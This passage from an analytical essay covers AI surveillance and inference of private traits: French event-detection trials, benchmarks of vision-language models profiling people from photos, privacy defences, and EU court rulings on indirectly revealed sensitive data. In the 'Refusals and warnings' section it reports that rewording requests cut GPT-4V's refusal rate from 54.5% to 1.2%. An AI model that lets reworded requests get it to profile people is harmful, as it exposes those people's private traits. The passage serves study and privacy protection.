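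There is less evidence that China exports software that detects ethnicity. Franco (2026), in *Beijing's Uyghur Surveillance Model Is Being Exported to Afghanistan*, argues that China is exporting its methods, but a country can copy the cameras and databases without that software. The clearest example of its use abroad comes from 2021, when the head of an Australian security company told the Los Angeles Times that he had found a "race" filter in Dahua software while going through footage for the police.

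The lack of recent documents is weak evidence that companies have stopped, because Huawei, Dahua and Hikvision all deleted material after outsiders found it. Future systems may also leave less evidence. A 2019 patent application by SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, describes searching footage for "a middle-aged Uyghur man with sunglasses and a beard". At the time, this required a classifier with a label for Uyghurs, and that label could appear in a manual or a tender. With a general vision-language model, an officer could type the same description into a search box, and no product page would need to mention Uyghurs.

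## Detecting suspicious behaviour in French public video

While Chinese police used public cameras to look for a kind of person, the software France has tested may look only for kinds of events. Article 10 of France's law of 19 May 2023 on the Paris Olympic and Paralympic Games let public bodies run AI on live video to detect a fixed list of events, such as a crowd surge or an abandoned bag. Most of what is known about the results comes from the official evaluation, the Comité d'évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025), often called the Vigouroux report.

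The practical case for the software is that there are too many cameras for staff to watch. The national railway, SNCF, has about 70,000 and only a few dozen people to monitor them. Cities including Nice and Marseille had started buying the software before 2023, although its legality was uncertain. In July 2022 the data protection authority, CNIL, said that only a specific law could authorise it on public streets.

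### Eight events and a human operator

A government decree lists the eight events:

- abandoned objects
- the presence or use of weapons
- a person or vehicle going against the normal direction of travel
- a person or vehicle in a prohibited or sensitive area
- a person on the ground after a fall
- crowd surges
- excessive crowd density
- fires

Operators may search for these only to protect sporting, recreational or cultural events that face a particular risk of terrorism or serious harm to people. The permission covers the venues, their surroundings and the public transport that serves them. A prefect, who represents the state locally, must authorise each use, and each authorisation lasts a month at most. The law forbids facial recognition, the processing of biometric data and links to other databases. An alert cannot by itself justify a prosecution or any other decision about a person.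 The public must normally be told about the software, but nobody has a right to object to it.

The suppliers trained their algorithms on short video clips labelled to show whether an event such as a fall took place. Before using the software, technicians drew a zone on each camera's picture and set thresholds, such as a number of people per square metre. The cameras then sent live video to a server, which checked it against these settings. When the video met the conditions for an alert, the server sent an operator the camera number, the time and the type of event. The alert did not mark the cause in the picture, so the operator had to find it, often by checking neighbouring cameras, before deciding whether to send anyone. The algorithms did not keep learning from the live video.

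Wintics supplied the software to the Paris police, SNCF and RATP, which runs the Paris metro. A competitor, Videtics, supplied the city of Cannes. Between April and December 2024, the four operators used the software at 33 events, on about 800 cameras in all.

### Alerts and false alarms

The table shows the main counts from the Comité d'évaluation. A false alarm here is an alert for something that did not happen.

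| Event | Operator and period | Alerts | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited area | RATP, Olympics | 1,546 | 324 (21%) |
| Prohibited area | SNCF, 56 days | 893 | 233 (26%) |
| Abandoned object | RATP, Olympics | 193 | 151 (78%) |
| Abandoned object | SNCF, 56 days | 629 | 423 (67%) |
| Crowd density | RATP, Olympics | 346 | 41 (12%) |
| Crowd density | Paris police, Paralympics | 401 | 42 (10%) |
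| Wrong direction | Paris police, Paralympics | 21 | 0 |
| Crowd surge | Paris police, Paralympics | 2 | 0 |
| Fire | Paris police, Paralympics | 7 | 3 (43%) |

The software was best at detecting density, direction and people in prohibited areas, but at the rowing venue in Vaires-sur-Marne, branches, animals and insects set off intrusion alerts. In stations, the software could mistake a passenger on the platform for one on the track, because a flat image loses depth. Operators also often set high density thresholds to limit alerts, which makes the density results look better than they should.

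During the Olympics, 168 of SNCF's 270 alerts for abandoned objects were false. Station furniture caused 94 of the false alerts, and things like puddles and reflections caused 35. The other 102 alerts were correct, but 81 of them were for cleaning equipment, and SNCF considered only the remaining 21 relevant.

Only Cannes tested weapon detection. At the film festival in May, people set off alerts by stretching out an arm or scratching their nose, while the software missed some police officers' guns. By the Christmas market, it could detect soldiers' weapons and a blunt katana someone had won at the fair. Fire detection reacted to car headlights, illuminated signs and fountains at sunset. Fall detection was so poor that the Paris police dropped it during set-up. In Cannes, the fall detection software classified the pavement as a person.

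During the 13 days of the film festival, 17 cameras in Cannes generated 37,194 alerts, or about two a minute, for a single officer on duty. Officers dealt with 25,639 of them, none of which required anyone to go to the scene.

These figures don't show how many events the software missed. To measure that, people would have to watch the same video, which the operators rarely arranged. The committee wanted staff to test the software by leaving bags or entering prohibited areas. RATP decided against staging a crowd surge in a closed station because it was unsure whether the law allowed it.

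The software rarely led to an intervention. SNCF reported seven over the whole period, and the committee counts only one by the Paris police. The committee attributes this partly to the unusually large number of officers at the Games, who would have noticed most problems anyway. The software was more useful in large, thinly guarded places like the far bank of the Marne at Vaires.

### When is an event suspicious?

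Two people watching the same video would usually agree on whether someone is walking against the flow, but whether that person is dangerous is a separate judgement. Article 10 describes such events as likely to "present or reveal" a risk of terrorism or serious harm. Each event is therefore a proxy for danger, and officials chose them in advance from a national analysis of risks to the Games.

The committee's figures allow a rough check on both steps. During the Olympics, RATP's software correctly detected 1,222 intrusions into prohibited areas, and staff considered 11 of them relevant. Many of the people it detected were RATP employees. The software has fairly good validity as a measure of whether someone is in a prohibited area, but very little as a measure of threat, even allowing for the cases that officers had already dealt with.

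Setting the thresholds also requires judgement. A suitcase may count as abandoned after a minute alone, even if its owner is standing just outside the picture. RATP set the speed threshold for a crowd surge so high that the software reported none during the Olympics. A lower threshold would have produced more alerts, probably including some for groups of people walking in the same direction, which SNCF's software sometimes reported as surges.

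Some systems elsewhere are designed to infer more. An annex to the evaluation, *Comparaison européenne et internationale sur les traitements algorithmiques en matière de vidéoprotection* (2025), describes a year-long trial at Willesden Green station on the London Underground, where passengers repeatedly set off an aggression alert just by raising an arm. The French list leaves out aggression, and the committee says the software performs no behavioural or emotional analysis. That is true if behavioural analysis means inferring intentions, as emotion recognition does, but the software still detects behaviour in the ordinary sense, such as walking the wrong way.

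SNCF staff suggested adding violent acts and automatic searches for individuals to the list of eight events, and a RATP employee wanted to find unlicensed street vendors. The committee also notes that newer products combine vision and language models, which it expects to be very capable but hard to regulate. The list would be much harder to enforce on a model that can answer any question about a picture than on software that can detect only those eight events.

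### People classified as objects

The software sometimes classified people who were sitting or standing still, particularly homeless people, as abandoned objects. The Comité d'évaluation considered this more serious than confusing a bag with a bench. If the operator doesn't notice the mistake, someone resting beside their bags may have to explain themselves to a security patrol. SNCF attributed all but 39 of its 168 false object alerts during the Olympics to furniture and the surroundings, so people can have caused at most 39, but the report gives no exact number.

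The Defender of Rights, France's human rights ombudsman, warned that such systems could also mistake equipment that disabled people need for unauthorised objects, though the committee recorded no case of this. Fall detection carries a similar risk, because the software could not tell people who had fallen from people who had chosen to lie or sit down. People whose disability makes them rest on the ground, or move in ways that are rare in the training clips, could set off more alerts than others, but nobody tested whether they did.

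The committee found no discriminatory use, and the operators denied any bias. But the alert logs contained only the date, time, camera and type of event, so nobody could tell from them whether some groups set off more false alarms. Hospitals that delete data on patients' race have the same problem.

People could do little to check for themselves. SNCF's web page about the experiment had 32 visitors during the Olympics. RATP received three requests for access to personal data, none from anyone its software had detected.

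Human operators are the main protection against these mistakes. The national human rights commission (CNCDH) warned in *Surveillance de l'espace public* (2024) that operators may follow the software's alerts without checking them, because people tend to defer to computers. RATP's staff seem to have avoided this during the Olympics, when they passed on only 14 of 2,085 alerts to the security control room. But frequent errors keep operators sceptical, and they might check less carefully if the software were usually right.

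### Is a silhouette biometric?

The French state holds that the software processes no biometric data. The GDPR defines these as data about physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics that "allow or confirm" a person's unique identification, and the Constitutional Council, which reviews French laws, used the same definition. Software that counts a crowd has to detect bodies, but it does not need to tell them apart. The Conseil d'État, which advises the government on bills and is the highest administrative court, accepted this reasoning. The committee adds that the software did not use gait, emotions, body temperature or the colour of people's clothes.

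La Quadrature du Net, a digital rights association, told the committee that a silhouette could itself count as biometric data. The Human Rights League went further and argued that the system could identify people by their gait. Both belong to the coalition behind OLN (2023), a brief that asked the Constitutional Council to strike down Article 10. The committee acknowledges that the status of silhouettes is disputed, but for now it accepts that operators may lawfully use an alert to find the same person on other cameras.

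The state has the better argument on the wording of the law, because describing a person's body is different from identifying the person. But the definition covers data that *allow* identification, whatever their purpose, and the committee reports no test of whether the numbers inside these networks could be used to tell people apart. Wang and Kosinski's experiment with a face recognition network showed that numbers computed for one task can be used to infer much more. SNCF's system deletes the analysed video immediately, which makes such use unlikely.

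Whether silhouettes count as biometric data matters more under Article 10 than under the GDPR. A fall detector identifies nobody, so it would normally escape the GDPR's stricter rules, but Article 10 forbids processing any biometric data. If a court decided that silhouettes were biometric, most of the experiment would become illegal. The EU AI Act defines biometric data without requiring that the data identify anyone.

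The associations' argument is stronger as a description of what happens to people. The software analyses everyone in view to find the one person in the wrong place, and an operator can then follow that person from camera to camera. In one case, an alert led an SNCF operator to a trespasser in a tunnel, and security staff booked the trespasser. Their report named the operator but did not mention the algorithm. The trespasser might have remained anonymous without the software, even though the software itself did not identify anyone.

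A system can also track an individual without biometric data. SNCF and RATP had joined Prevent, a European research programme to find the owners of abandoned bags by searching footage from other cameras for people with similar clothes or overall shape. The programme classed this as non-biometric. Most people would probably find such a search more intrusive than a fall detector that analyses their posture, but only the fall detector depends on how their body moves. The 2023 law did not allow these searches, and the two companies cancelled the trials planned for 2024.

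In its 2022 opinion, CNIL applies data protection law even to images of people that the operator destroys almost immediately. It also says that algorithms for detecting "suspicious" behaviour change both the degree and the nature of public surveillance, and can affect how people exercise their freedoms. CNIL objects here to the inference and its use, so its objection would apply to any category of data, biometric or not.

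### What the law allows now

The Constitutional Council (Conseil constitutionnel, 2023) upheld Article 10 because of its safeguards, including human control and the ban on facial recognition. Its one condition was that a prefect must end an authorisation immediately when the reasons for it no longer apply, whereas the law said that the prefect "may" do so.

The first experiment ended on 31 March 2025. Parliament had tried to extend it through a law on transport security, but the Council struck out the extension that April because it had not even an indirect link to the original bill (La Quadrature du Net, 2025). The ruling was procedural, so the Council could still accept the same measure in another law. Parliament then revived the experiment in its legislation for the 2030 Winter Olympics.

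By July 2026 the experiment was due to end on 31 December 2027, and the government was asking the Assemblée nationale, the lower house, to extend it to the end of 2030. A rival amendment would have widened the experiment to more buildings and public places. Amirshahi, Arrighi and colleagues, from the green group, wanted to keep the 2027 date because no evaluation had convincingly shown that the software was effective. The Vigouroux report largely supports their view of the software on interventions, but less so on detecting people in prohibited areas.

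Outside the experiment, a local authority may not use algorithms on live video from its street cameras, even to detect illegally dumped rubbish, according to CNIL's *Caméras augmentées sur la voie publique* (2024). Police may use video analysis software on recordings in criminal investigations, under separate rules. Earlier court challenges to municipal systems, including Marseille's, mostly ended without a decision on whether the software was legal.

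Shops want software that infers more than is needed to detect any event on the official list. The company Veesion sells a system that analyses customers' gestures for signs of theft. CNIL found that the system did not comply with the GDPR, and in June 2024 a judge at the Conseil d'État refused to suspend that finding, partly because Article 10 covers only the safety of major events. A bill in the Assemblée nationale proposed to allow algorithmic video in shops, and the member responsible for it rewrote the text to include Article 10's safeguards. But Parliament designed those safeguards for events that an operator can confirm by looking at the picture, and an operator who sees a customer's hand move towards a pocket cannot confirm that the customer intends to steal.

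## Profiling people from their everyday photos and videos

Unlike the French software, a vision-language model isn't limited to a fixed list of events. It can read signs, recognise logos and tell a student's room from a family kitchen. It can combine such details to guess where someone lives, what they earn, whether they are ill or which religion they follow, without separate training for each attribute. Often it can do this without a face in the picture.

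*Private Attribute Inference from Images with Vision-Language Models* (Tömekçe, Vero and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a student's room. OpenAI's GPT-4V recognised the logo of the Green Bay Packers, an American football team, on the wall and inferred that the student lived in Wisconsin.

### Rooms on Reddit

Tömekçe and colleagues built an early benchmark for this kind of inference. They collected pictures from Reddit, where most people post under pseudonyms, and mainly chose pictures of rooms and objects. They recorded what they could infer about each user's home location, age, sex, income, occupation, education and marital status, and about where the picture was taken. This gave them 554 labels. They left out race and mental health for ethical reasons.

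GPT-4V did best of the seven models, matching 77.6% of the labels. It still matched 76.4% when no part of a person was visible. The best of the open models, which anyone can download and run, reached 66.4%. GPT-4V was weakest on income, at 46%. It scored 87% on home location, but that includes answers that got only the country right. The score falls to 58% if the answer has to be as precise as the label.

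These scores don't show how much a typical photograph gives away, because the researchers searched parts of Reddit where they expected suitable pictures and recorded an attribute only when they could infer it reliably themselves. The 77.6% is therefore the share of human inferences that the model could repeat. Labelling the pictures took the researchers about 40 hours, which they valued at $1,400, while GPT-4V took five minutes and cost $12. Ordinary pictures used to be fairly private because few people would spend that long examining a stranger's photographs.

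### Three photographs and a diagnosis

Suppose a woman posts three photographs over a year. The first shows a kitchen shelf with rice flour and corn tortillas. The second shows a birthday cake with two toasters behind it. The third shows a plastic lunchbox on a table laid for a wedding dinner. Coeliac disease, in which gluten damages the gut, would explain all three, because people with it avoid wheat, may keep a separate toaster free of crumbs and can't always trust a caterer.

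Suppose 1% of people have the disease, and each of these photos is ten times as common in their albums as in other people's. If the photos are independent of one another within each group, the first raises the probability that she has the disease from 1% to 9%, the second to 50% and the third to 91%.

None of the three photographs is health data in the ordinary sense. Each has a common explanation unrelated to illness, and no single one makes the disease likely. If a law listed pictures of toasters as health data, it would cover most pictures of kitchens. A company that checked the album for sensitive data one picture at a time would find none. A model can draw a conclusion about her health only by combining the pictures. The law may then treat the pictures themselves as sensitive, depending on how indirect a disclosure the courts accept.

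The 91% figure also assumes that the clues are independent. Suppose another 1% of people live with someone who has the disease, and their albums are just as likely to contain the same kinds of pictures. The probability that the woman is ill falls to about 48%. If her husband has the disease, the model has correctly detected an illness in the household but may attribute it to the wrong person. An insurer that relied on the result would treat her as ill, and she might never learn that the inference was based partly on a picture of a toaster.

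Liu, Le and Carlsson call such combinations "privacy chains". Many of a model's answers about separate pictures seemed harmless, but the researchers used software to compile them into timelines of a person's private behaviour. *MultiPriv* (2025) tested more than 50 models on 36 attributes and concluded that the risk comes mainly from models' ability to reason about what they detect, and less from detection itself.

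### Ten photographs each

PAPI, a benchmark that Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Eye of Sherlock Holmes*, built to test profiling from several pictures at once, contains ten photographs from each of 251 volunteers in 31 occupations. The volunteers described themselves on 12 attributes:

- age, sex and region
- health, hygiene and daily routine
- income, spending power and occupation
- personality type, social activity and leadership

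Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 79.7 out of 100 on average when given all ten pictures and a single request. A system that ran the same model in several stages scored 90.5. People who studied the same kind of album and could use search engines scored 75.5. They took more than 11 minutes per album, while the system took less than three and a half.

In a test on 50 volunteers, Claude's score with a single request rose from 62 with five pictures to 80 with ten. Some of this increase comes from how the researchers collected the pictures. They asked volunteers to choose ten that subtly reflected their attributes, so leaving out half may have removed the only clue to someone's job. The researchers also checked that the pictures fitted the attributes, and some volunteers supplied similar public pictures instead of their own. An ordinary camera roll would contain more pictures but probably fewer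 clues in each.

The scoring also allowed partial credit, so a score of 90.5 doesn't mean that 90.5% of the answers were right. For attributes such as health and income, the researchers measured how far each guess was from the truth. For age, region, occupation and personality type, they had Claude 3.7 Sonnet grade how similar each answer was to the truth. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had the highest score, therefore graded some of its own answers.

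PAPI is still the most relevant of these benchmarks to privacy law because it includes health, one of the GDPR's special categories of data. Tömekçe and colleagues tested none of those categories.

### Are models better than people at this?

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *The Pervasive Blind Spot* that AI models can infer personal details from everyday videos. They collected 508 videos that 58 people in China had already published, and asked models to infer each person's gender, age, education, marital status, income, location and occupation. The models included GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and several versions of Alibaba's Qwen. Sixty people tried the same task.

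Zhang and colleagues call the models' ability "superhuman". In the best case, GPT-4o mini inferred occupation with 77% accuracy, compared with 30% for people. But the models could answer "unknown", and their accuracy excluded those answers. GPT-4o mini named an occupation only 3.5% of the time, so it was right in less than 3% of all cases. People could also answer "unknown", but they never did for occupation. Qwen-VL-Max, which attempted about three quarters of the videos, correctly identified occupation in 27% of all videos and gender in 59%, compared with 30% and 67% for people.

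A model that rarely answers can still be dangerous. At its best rates, GPT-4o mini would name an occupation for 35,000 out of a million videos and be right about nearly 27,000 of them. A stalker targeting one person would usually get no answer, but a fraudster who could choose among victims would have many to choose from.

Zhang and colleagues also argue that video reveals more than still images because it shows behaviour over time. Their evidence is mixed. One Qwen model was better at inferring age from a whole video (54%) than from single frames (47%), but slightly worse at inferring education. In a comparison across attributes, whole videos did better than single frames by only 0.8 percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

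Scores for inferring income depend strongly on the benchmark. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 79 for income on PAPI with a single request. On the videos, it chose the right income band out of six 19% of the time, compared with 17% for random guessing. In *Auditing M-LLMs for Privacy Risks* (2025), which used a synthetic benchmark, no model scored above 6 for income, although the models almost always identified sex correctly once they had pictures. The PAPI result alone is therefore weak evidence for a general claim that AI can infer income from photos.

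These models are no longer current. More recent studies have tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but mainly on location, relationships and judgements of privacy risk. Tömekçe and colleagues found that models with better general abilities also inferred more. Newer models would therefore probably score higher on all these benchmarks, although they still couldn't infer an income that the pictures don't reflect.

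### Whose answer counts as true?

PAPI's volunteers described themselves, which is the best ground truth available for most of these attributes. Tömekçe and colleagues instead used their own guesses as labels, then read each poster's last 100 comments and dropped any label that the comments contradicted. If a poster never mentioned their income, the guess could remain as the label. A model that shares the researchers' assumptions about what a woman's room looks like will score well on sex, whether or not those assumptions are true.

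The video study shows how unreliable such guesses can be. When Zhang and colleagues compared people's answers, the highest agreement for any attribute was 0.06, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, so labels taken from these annotators would have been mostly noise. People also judged 62% of the video makers to be single, when 52% were. Their confidence was almost unrelated to whether they were right.

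*Which private attributes do VLMs agree on and predict well?* (2026) identifies attributes on which open models strongly agree. This agreement does not establish that the predictions are accurate, because models trained on similar pictures and captions can make the same mistakes.

### Clues that can be checked

The inference from the student's room is easier to examine than those from X-rays or portraits. Nobody can say which part of an X-ray reveals a patient's race, or fully explain what a classifier finds in a portrait, but anyone can check that the logo is on the student's wall and that the team plays in Wisconsin. The step from supporting the team to living in the state is statistical, and somebody could test it by finding out how many of the team's fans live elsewhere.

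The clues a model cites can be easy to understand but very weak. In one of the videos, a model inferred that the person filming was a woman partly because the camera moved slowly and lingered on reflections in water, and that she was single because no partner or relative appeared. Zhang and colleagues warn that wrong guesses of this kind could exclude people from advertisements for well-paid jobs. Liu and colleagues found a different bias on PAPI, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o too often placed people in higher social and economic groups.

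Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a model's stated reasons matched what it relied on. They asked it how much each object had contributed to its inferences, then hid the objects and ran the model again. When mobile phones appeared, the model attributed 93% of its location inferences to them, but hiding the phones made those inferences almost nine percentage points more accurate. The stated contributions matched the measured effects fairly well for gender but had no reliable relationship to them for location.

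A person who receives such an explanation could at least dispute the facts in it. The woman with two toasters could say that one is her husband's, but that would reveal his illness, and the company might then hold accurate health data about him.

### What people expect

Many people already assume that apps analyse their pictures. In *Impressively Scary* (2025), 15 participants thought social media companies would use vision models to infer more about them, while only four mentioned better features. Most expected the companies to estimate demographics such as age.

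People are less prepared for what a particular picture reveals. In *VeilLens*, Jin, Li and Sun (2026) showed 25 people examples of what a model had inferred, mostly about location, from ordinary photographs. Participants rated their surprise at an average of 4.75 on a seven-point scale. In interviews with Zhang and colleagues, one participant realised that viewers could find his or her university from the videos and then look up student records. Another knew that the videos identified a school but did not think it mattered. Some participants never posted videos.

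*Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* (2026) notes that earlier studies of phone permissions tested whether people understood which data they were sharing, but not whether they knew that an app could infer their health from their calendar. People who give an app access to their photo album may likewise not know what it can infer from the photos. *Through Their Eyes* (2025) reports that people who have seen inferences drawn from their own data tend to object to other companies using the sensitive ones, but some people feel powerless and hope that online services will act in their interests.

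### Refusals and warnings

Companies train models to refuse some questions about people. When Tömekçe and colleagues asked GPT-4V directly, it refused 54.5% of the time, but only 1.2% after they reworded the request. Training commercial models to refuse more reliably would not affect open models, which people can run on their own computers.

Newer models refuse some requests much more consistently. In *Physiognomy Revisited* (2026), versions of GPT and Gemini refused more than 90% of requests to compare people's sexual orientation from pictures. However, the same models often agreed to edit a photograph to make the person look "gay" or "straight". The refusals stop the models from labelling a particular person, but the edits still spread the idea that orientation has a recognisable look.

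Refusing every question that might reveal something private would make a model much less useful, for example to a blind user who needs to know what is on the kitchen shelf. Liu and colleagues note that describing a picture relies on many of the same details as profiling the person who took it.

A platform could instead use a model to warn people before they post. Tsaprazlis, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Privacy*, tested how well models judge the privacy risk of a picture, including the risk from combined details. In their example, a hospital wristband, a room number and a distinctive medical device could together identify a patient. They labelled 6,736 images for 22 attributes and sorted the attributes into four levels: attributes that identify someone alone, such as a face; attributes that are sensitive or identifying once linked to a person, such as a name or an illness;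 attributes that matter in combination, such as age and occupation; and mostly harmless context. From these they calculated a risk score between 0 and 1 for each image.

Without guidance, GPT-5.2 underestimated the risk by an average of 0.20 and Gemini 3 Flash by 0.17. Most of this error disappeared when the researchers gave the models the four levels. In another test, they told Gemini 3 Flash to assume that all faces were anonymous, and it often rated pictures of medical settings as almost risk-free. A warning system with that weakness would miss many of the pictures people need to be warned about.

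The labels that Tsaprazlis and colleagues tested against are uncertain. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash produced them, so Gemini was tested partly against its own labels, and people checked only 65 images. For race, emotional state and lifestyle, agreement was only 55–68%. The scoring also limits how much a combination of details can count, because no number of third-level details in a picture can outweigh a single second-level one. A picture of rice flour, two toasters and a lunchbox would score as a health risk only if the labelling models had already inferred the illness. *Assessing Visual Privacy Risks in Multimodal AI* (2025), an earlier taxonomy by the same group, left out combinations altogether to keep the evaluation simple.

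### Blurring, noise and edits

People can also change a picture before posting it. *PrivMark* (2026) found that blurring and pixelation removed many personal attributes from models' descriptions, but LLaVA and Qwen models were hardly more likely to refuse a direct question. Gender was the hardest attribute to hide, because a model that mentions a person usually has to choose a word like "he" or "woman".

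Other methods alter pixels in ways that disrupt models but that people barely notice. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Who Can See Through You?* that with their method, models answered fewer than 25% of private questions about 522 images but more than 88% of ordinary ones. *Imperceptible and Reversible Adversarial Examples against Vision-Language Models for Privacy Protection* (2026) reports a 45% drop in models' performance on the pictures that Tömekçe and colleagues collected.

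Jin and colleagues compared several defences against newer models. Their own tool, VeilLens, uses one model to find revealing details, replaces the ones the user selects with generated content, and checks what a model can still infer. The table shows how often Gemini 3.1 Pro could identify where 500 street pictures from 18 European cities were taken.

| Defence | Within 500 metres | Within 10 km |
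|---|---|---|
| None | 40.2% | 74.4% |
| Blurring text | 37.6% | 70.0% |
| MM-PGD (pixel changes aimed at older vision models) | 30.4% | 60.8% |
| Random noise | 28.0% | 57.8% |
| GeoShield (pixel changes aimed at location) | 25.2% | 49.8% |
| Editing by GPT-Image-2 | 17.4% | 38.2% |
| VeilLens | 14.6% | 36.4% |

Hiding street signs and other text barely helped, presumably because the buildings and roads were still visible. Of the two specialised methods, one did worse than random noise and the other only slightly better. Even after VeilLens edited the pictures, the model placed more than a third of them within 10 km of where they were taken.

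The 40% for unprotected pictures is probably too high for most holiday photographs, because the test pictures came from dashboard cameras and showed plenty of street. On 200 more varied street pictures from cities around the world, Gemini 3 Flash was within 500 metres 14.5% of the time, compared with 41.6% on the European set. VeilLens reduced the 14.5% to 4.5%, but even 4.5% could be too high for someone hiding from a violent former partner. Privacy International's *Nowhere to Hide?* lists tracking and threats to women among the dangers of locating people from pictures, although the GDPR does not count location as a special category.

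Editing also changes the record of what happened. VeilLens altered about a fifth of the pixels in the European street pictures on average, and a family may not want an invented shopfront behind their child. Still, participants preferred the protected version in 106 of 150 responses, and 13 of the 25 said they would be willing to use the tool. In its standard form, VeilLens sends the original picture to GPT-5, so users have to share the details they want to hide with one company. Jin and colleagues suggest running a model on protected hardware instead. Users would still have to edit each picture before posting it, so the tool would not protect albums already online or pictures that their friends post.

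## European courts and sensitive facts that data reveal indirectly

Whether an album of kitchen photographs counts as health data depends on how indirect the inference from the photographs to an illness can be. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which has the final say on what the GDPR means, has held in a series of rulings since 2022 that data can count as sensitive even when they reveal a sensitive fact only indirectly. The data in those cases were names, website visits and orders for medicine, so applying the rulings to photographs takes some argument.

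### A spouse's name on a public form

Lithuanian law required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, and the country's ethics commission published most of each declaration online, including the name of the person's spouse or partner. *OT v Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (CJEU, C-184/20, 2022) began when the commission found that one head had not filed a declaration. A court in Vilnius asked the CJEU whether publishing a partner's name counted as processing special categories of data, since readers could work out the couple's sexual orientation from it.

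The wording of Article 9 was ambiguous. It bans processing data "revealing" ethnic origin, political opinions, beliefs or union membership, and data "concerning" health, sex life or sexual orientation. The judges accepted that "revealing" easily includes facts a reader has to deduce, while "concerning" seems to require a closer link. On that reading, a husband's name might reveal a man's orientation without concerning it. The law firm Bird & Bird notes in *What is in a name?* that the Court could have chosen this narrower interpretation.

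The Court rejected the narrow reading of "concerning" because the GDPR's own definition of data "concerning" health refers to data that "reveal" a person's health. It added that letting indirect disclosures escape the stricter rules would undermine the law's aim of a high level of protection. Data therefore fall under Article 9 if they can reveal a listed fact through "an intellectual operation involving comparison or deduction". The Court's formal answer covers only the online publication of data that may disclose sexual orientation, but its reasoning applies to the whole list. Inside Privacy's *Special category data by inference* also interprets the ruling this broadly and expects significant practical consequences.

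The court reached this result even though the ethics commission wanted to prevent corruption and had no interest in anyone's orientation. The judges also didn't examine how reliable the deduction was, although a man with a wife may be bisexual, and names like Alex and Pat are a poor guide to gender. Heterosexuality is also a sexual orientation, so the ruling, taken literally, makes even a straight couple's wedding announcement in a local newspaper sensitive data.

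Elsewhere in the judgment, the Court observed that combining published details can build up "a particularly detailed picture" of people's private lives. An album of photographs can do the same, but the Court was assessing how serious the intrusion was, not deciding which data belong on the list of sensitive categories.

### Wrong guesses and unintended ones

In July 2023, the CJEU ruled on a dispute between Meta and Germany's competition authority (C-252/21). Meta collected data about its users' visits to other websites and apps and linked this data to their Facebook accounts. The German court handling the case gave gay dating sites and political parties' websites as examples. The CJEU held that collecting and linking data about such visits falls under Article 9 if it can reveal a listed fact about the user or somebody else. National courts must check whether the particular data can do so.

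The judgment also settled, as the Lithuanian case had only implied, that the ban applies even if the information is incorrect and even if the company wasn't trying to obtain it. A historian who visits a far-right party's website for research has the same protection as a supporter. The Court added that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them, one sensitive item is enough to bring the whole set under the ban.

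Protecting false information matters a great deal for classifiers, because otherwise a company could defend a bad classifier by pointing out how often it was wrong. Of every eight men that the dating-site model flagged as gay from one photograph, about seven would be straight. Under the Meta ruling, the label is sensitive data for those seven as well.

The third case, C-21/23, concerned a German pharmacist who sold medicines through Amazon's marketplace. A competitor sued because the customers had not explicitly consented to the processing of health data. The medicines needed no prescription, so a buyer might have wanted them for a child, or to keep in a cupboard. An advocate general, who advises the Court before it rules, had considered any conclusion about a customer's health too speculative. The Court disagreed in October 2024. As Rijo summarises the ruling, an order from an online pharmacy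 is health data even without a diagnosis. It is enough that the medicine is probably for the customer.

The Court did not say how probable a conclusion has to be for the underlying data to count as sensitive. In the example of the woman with coeliac disease, three photographs together indicated a 91% probability of the illness. If an order for hay fever tablets counts as health data, those photographs presumably do too. The first photograph alone is a much harder case, because a company that inferred illness from such pictures would be wrong ten times out of eleven.

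If her husband had the disease instead, Article 9 would still cover the album, because under the Meta ruling the sensitive fact can concern another person.

### Shopping baskets and public statements

German judges have since applied this reasoning to everyday purchases. Rijo reports that on 28 November 2025, in a case about payment records, the Administrative Court of Wiesbaden found that the contents of a shopping cart may be sensitive data. The word "may" is important because most shopping is for things like bread and washing powder. Of the data in all these cases, purchases are the most like a photo album, since both include a few revealing items among many ordinary ones.

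Target's pregnancy prediction would be a harder case than a pharmacy order. A single medicine often indicates an illness, whereas ordinary purchases indicate a pregnancy only in combination, and only to someone who has analysed many other customers' shopping. The CJEU's phrase "comparison or deduction" is broad enough to include such an analysis, but the court's cases involved much simpler deductions.

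A company that processes sensitive data may still be able to rely on one of Article 9's ten exceptions. For pictures on the internet, the most obvious is the exception for data that a person has "manifestly made public", but the Court interprets it narrowly. In C-446/21, another case against Meta, a man had spoken about his sexual orientation at a public panel. According to Rijo, the judges held that this did not entitle Meta to aggregate and analyse other data about his orientation for personalised advertising. A person who posts a portrait has usually said nothing about their orientation, so the exception is even less likely to cover what a model infers from the portrait.

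These rulings make it easier for data to fall within the categories listed in Article 9, but they don't add new categories. Income, location and most emotions remain outside Article 9, no matter how easily a model can infer them.

### When is a photograph sensitive data?

Under recital 51 of the GDPR's explanatory preamble, processing photographs does not automatically mean processing special categories of data, because a photograph is biometric data only when someone processes it by technical means that allow unique identification or authentication. This establishes only that photographs are not automatically biometric, though people sometimes take it to mean that they are not sensitive. A photograph can still reveal an illness or a religion, and then the Court's rulings on indirect disclosure apply.

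The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the umbrella group of data protection authorities, gave more detailed advice in its 2019 guidelines on video devices. Footage of somebody who wears glasses or uses a wheelchair is not in itself special category data, but it becomes so when someone processes it to deduce a fact listed in Article 9. The article therefore applies to using a hospital camera to monitor a patient's condition, and to using footage of identifiable people at a strike to deduce their political opinions. It does not apply to a shop that estimates its customers' age and gender to choose advertisements, as long as the shop's system doesn't identify people or process other sensitive data. By the same reasoning, the age and gender part of Network Rail's trial would also fall outside Article 9.

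The Council of Europe takes the same approach, which is sensible but depends on purpose. The CJEU has since held that a company's purpose doesn't matter.

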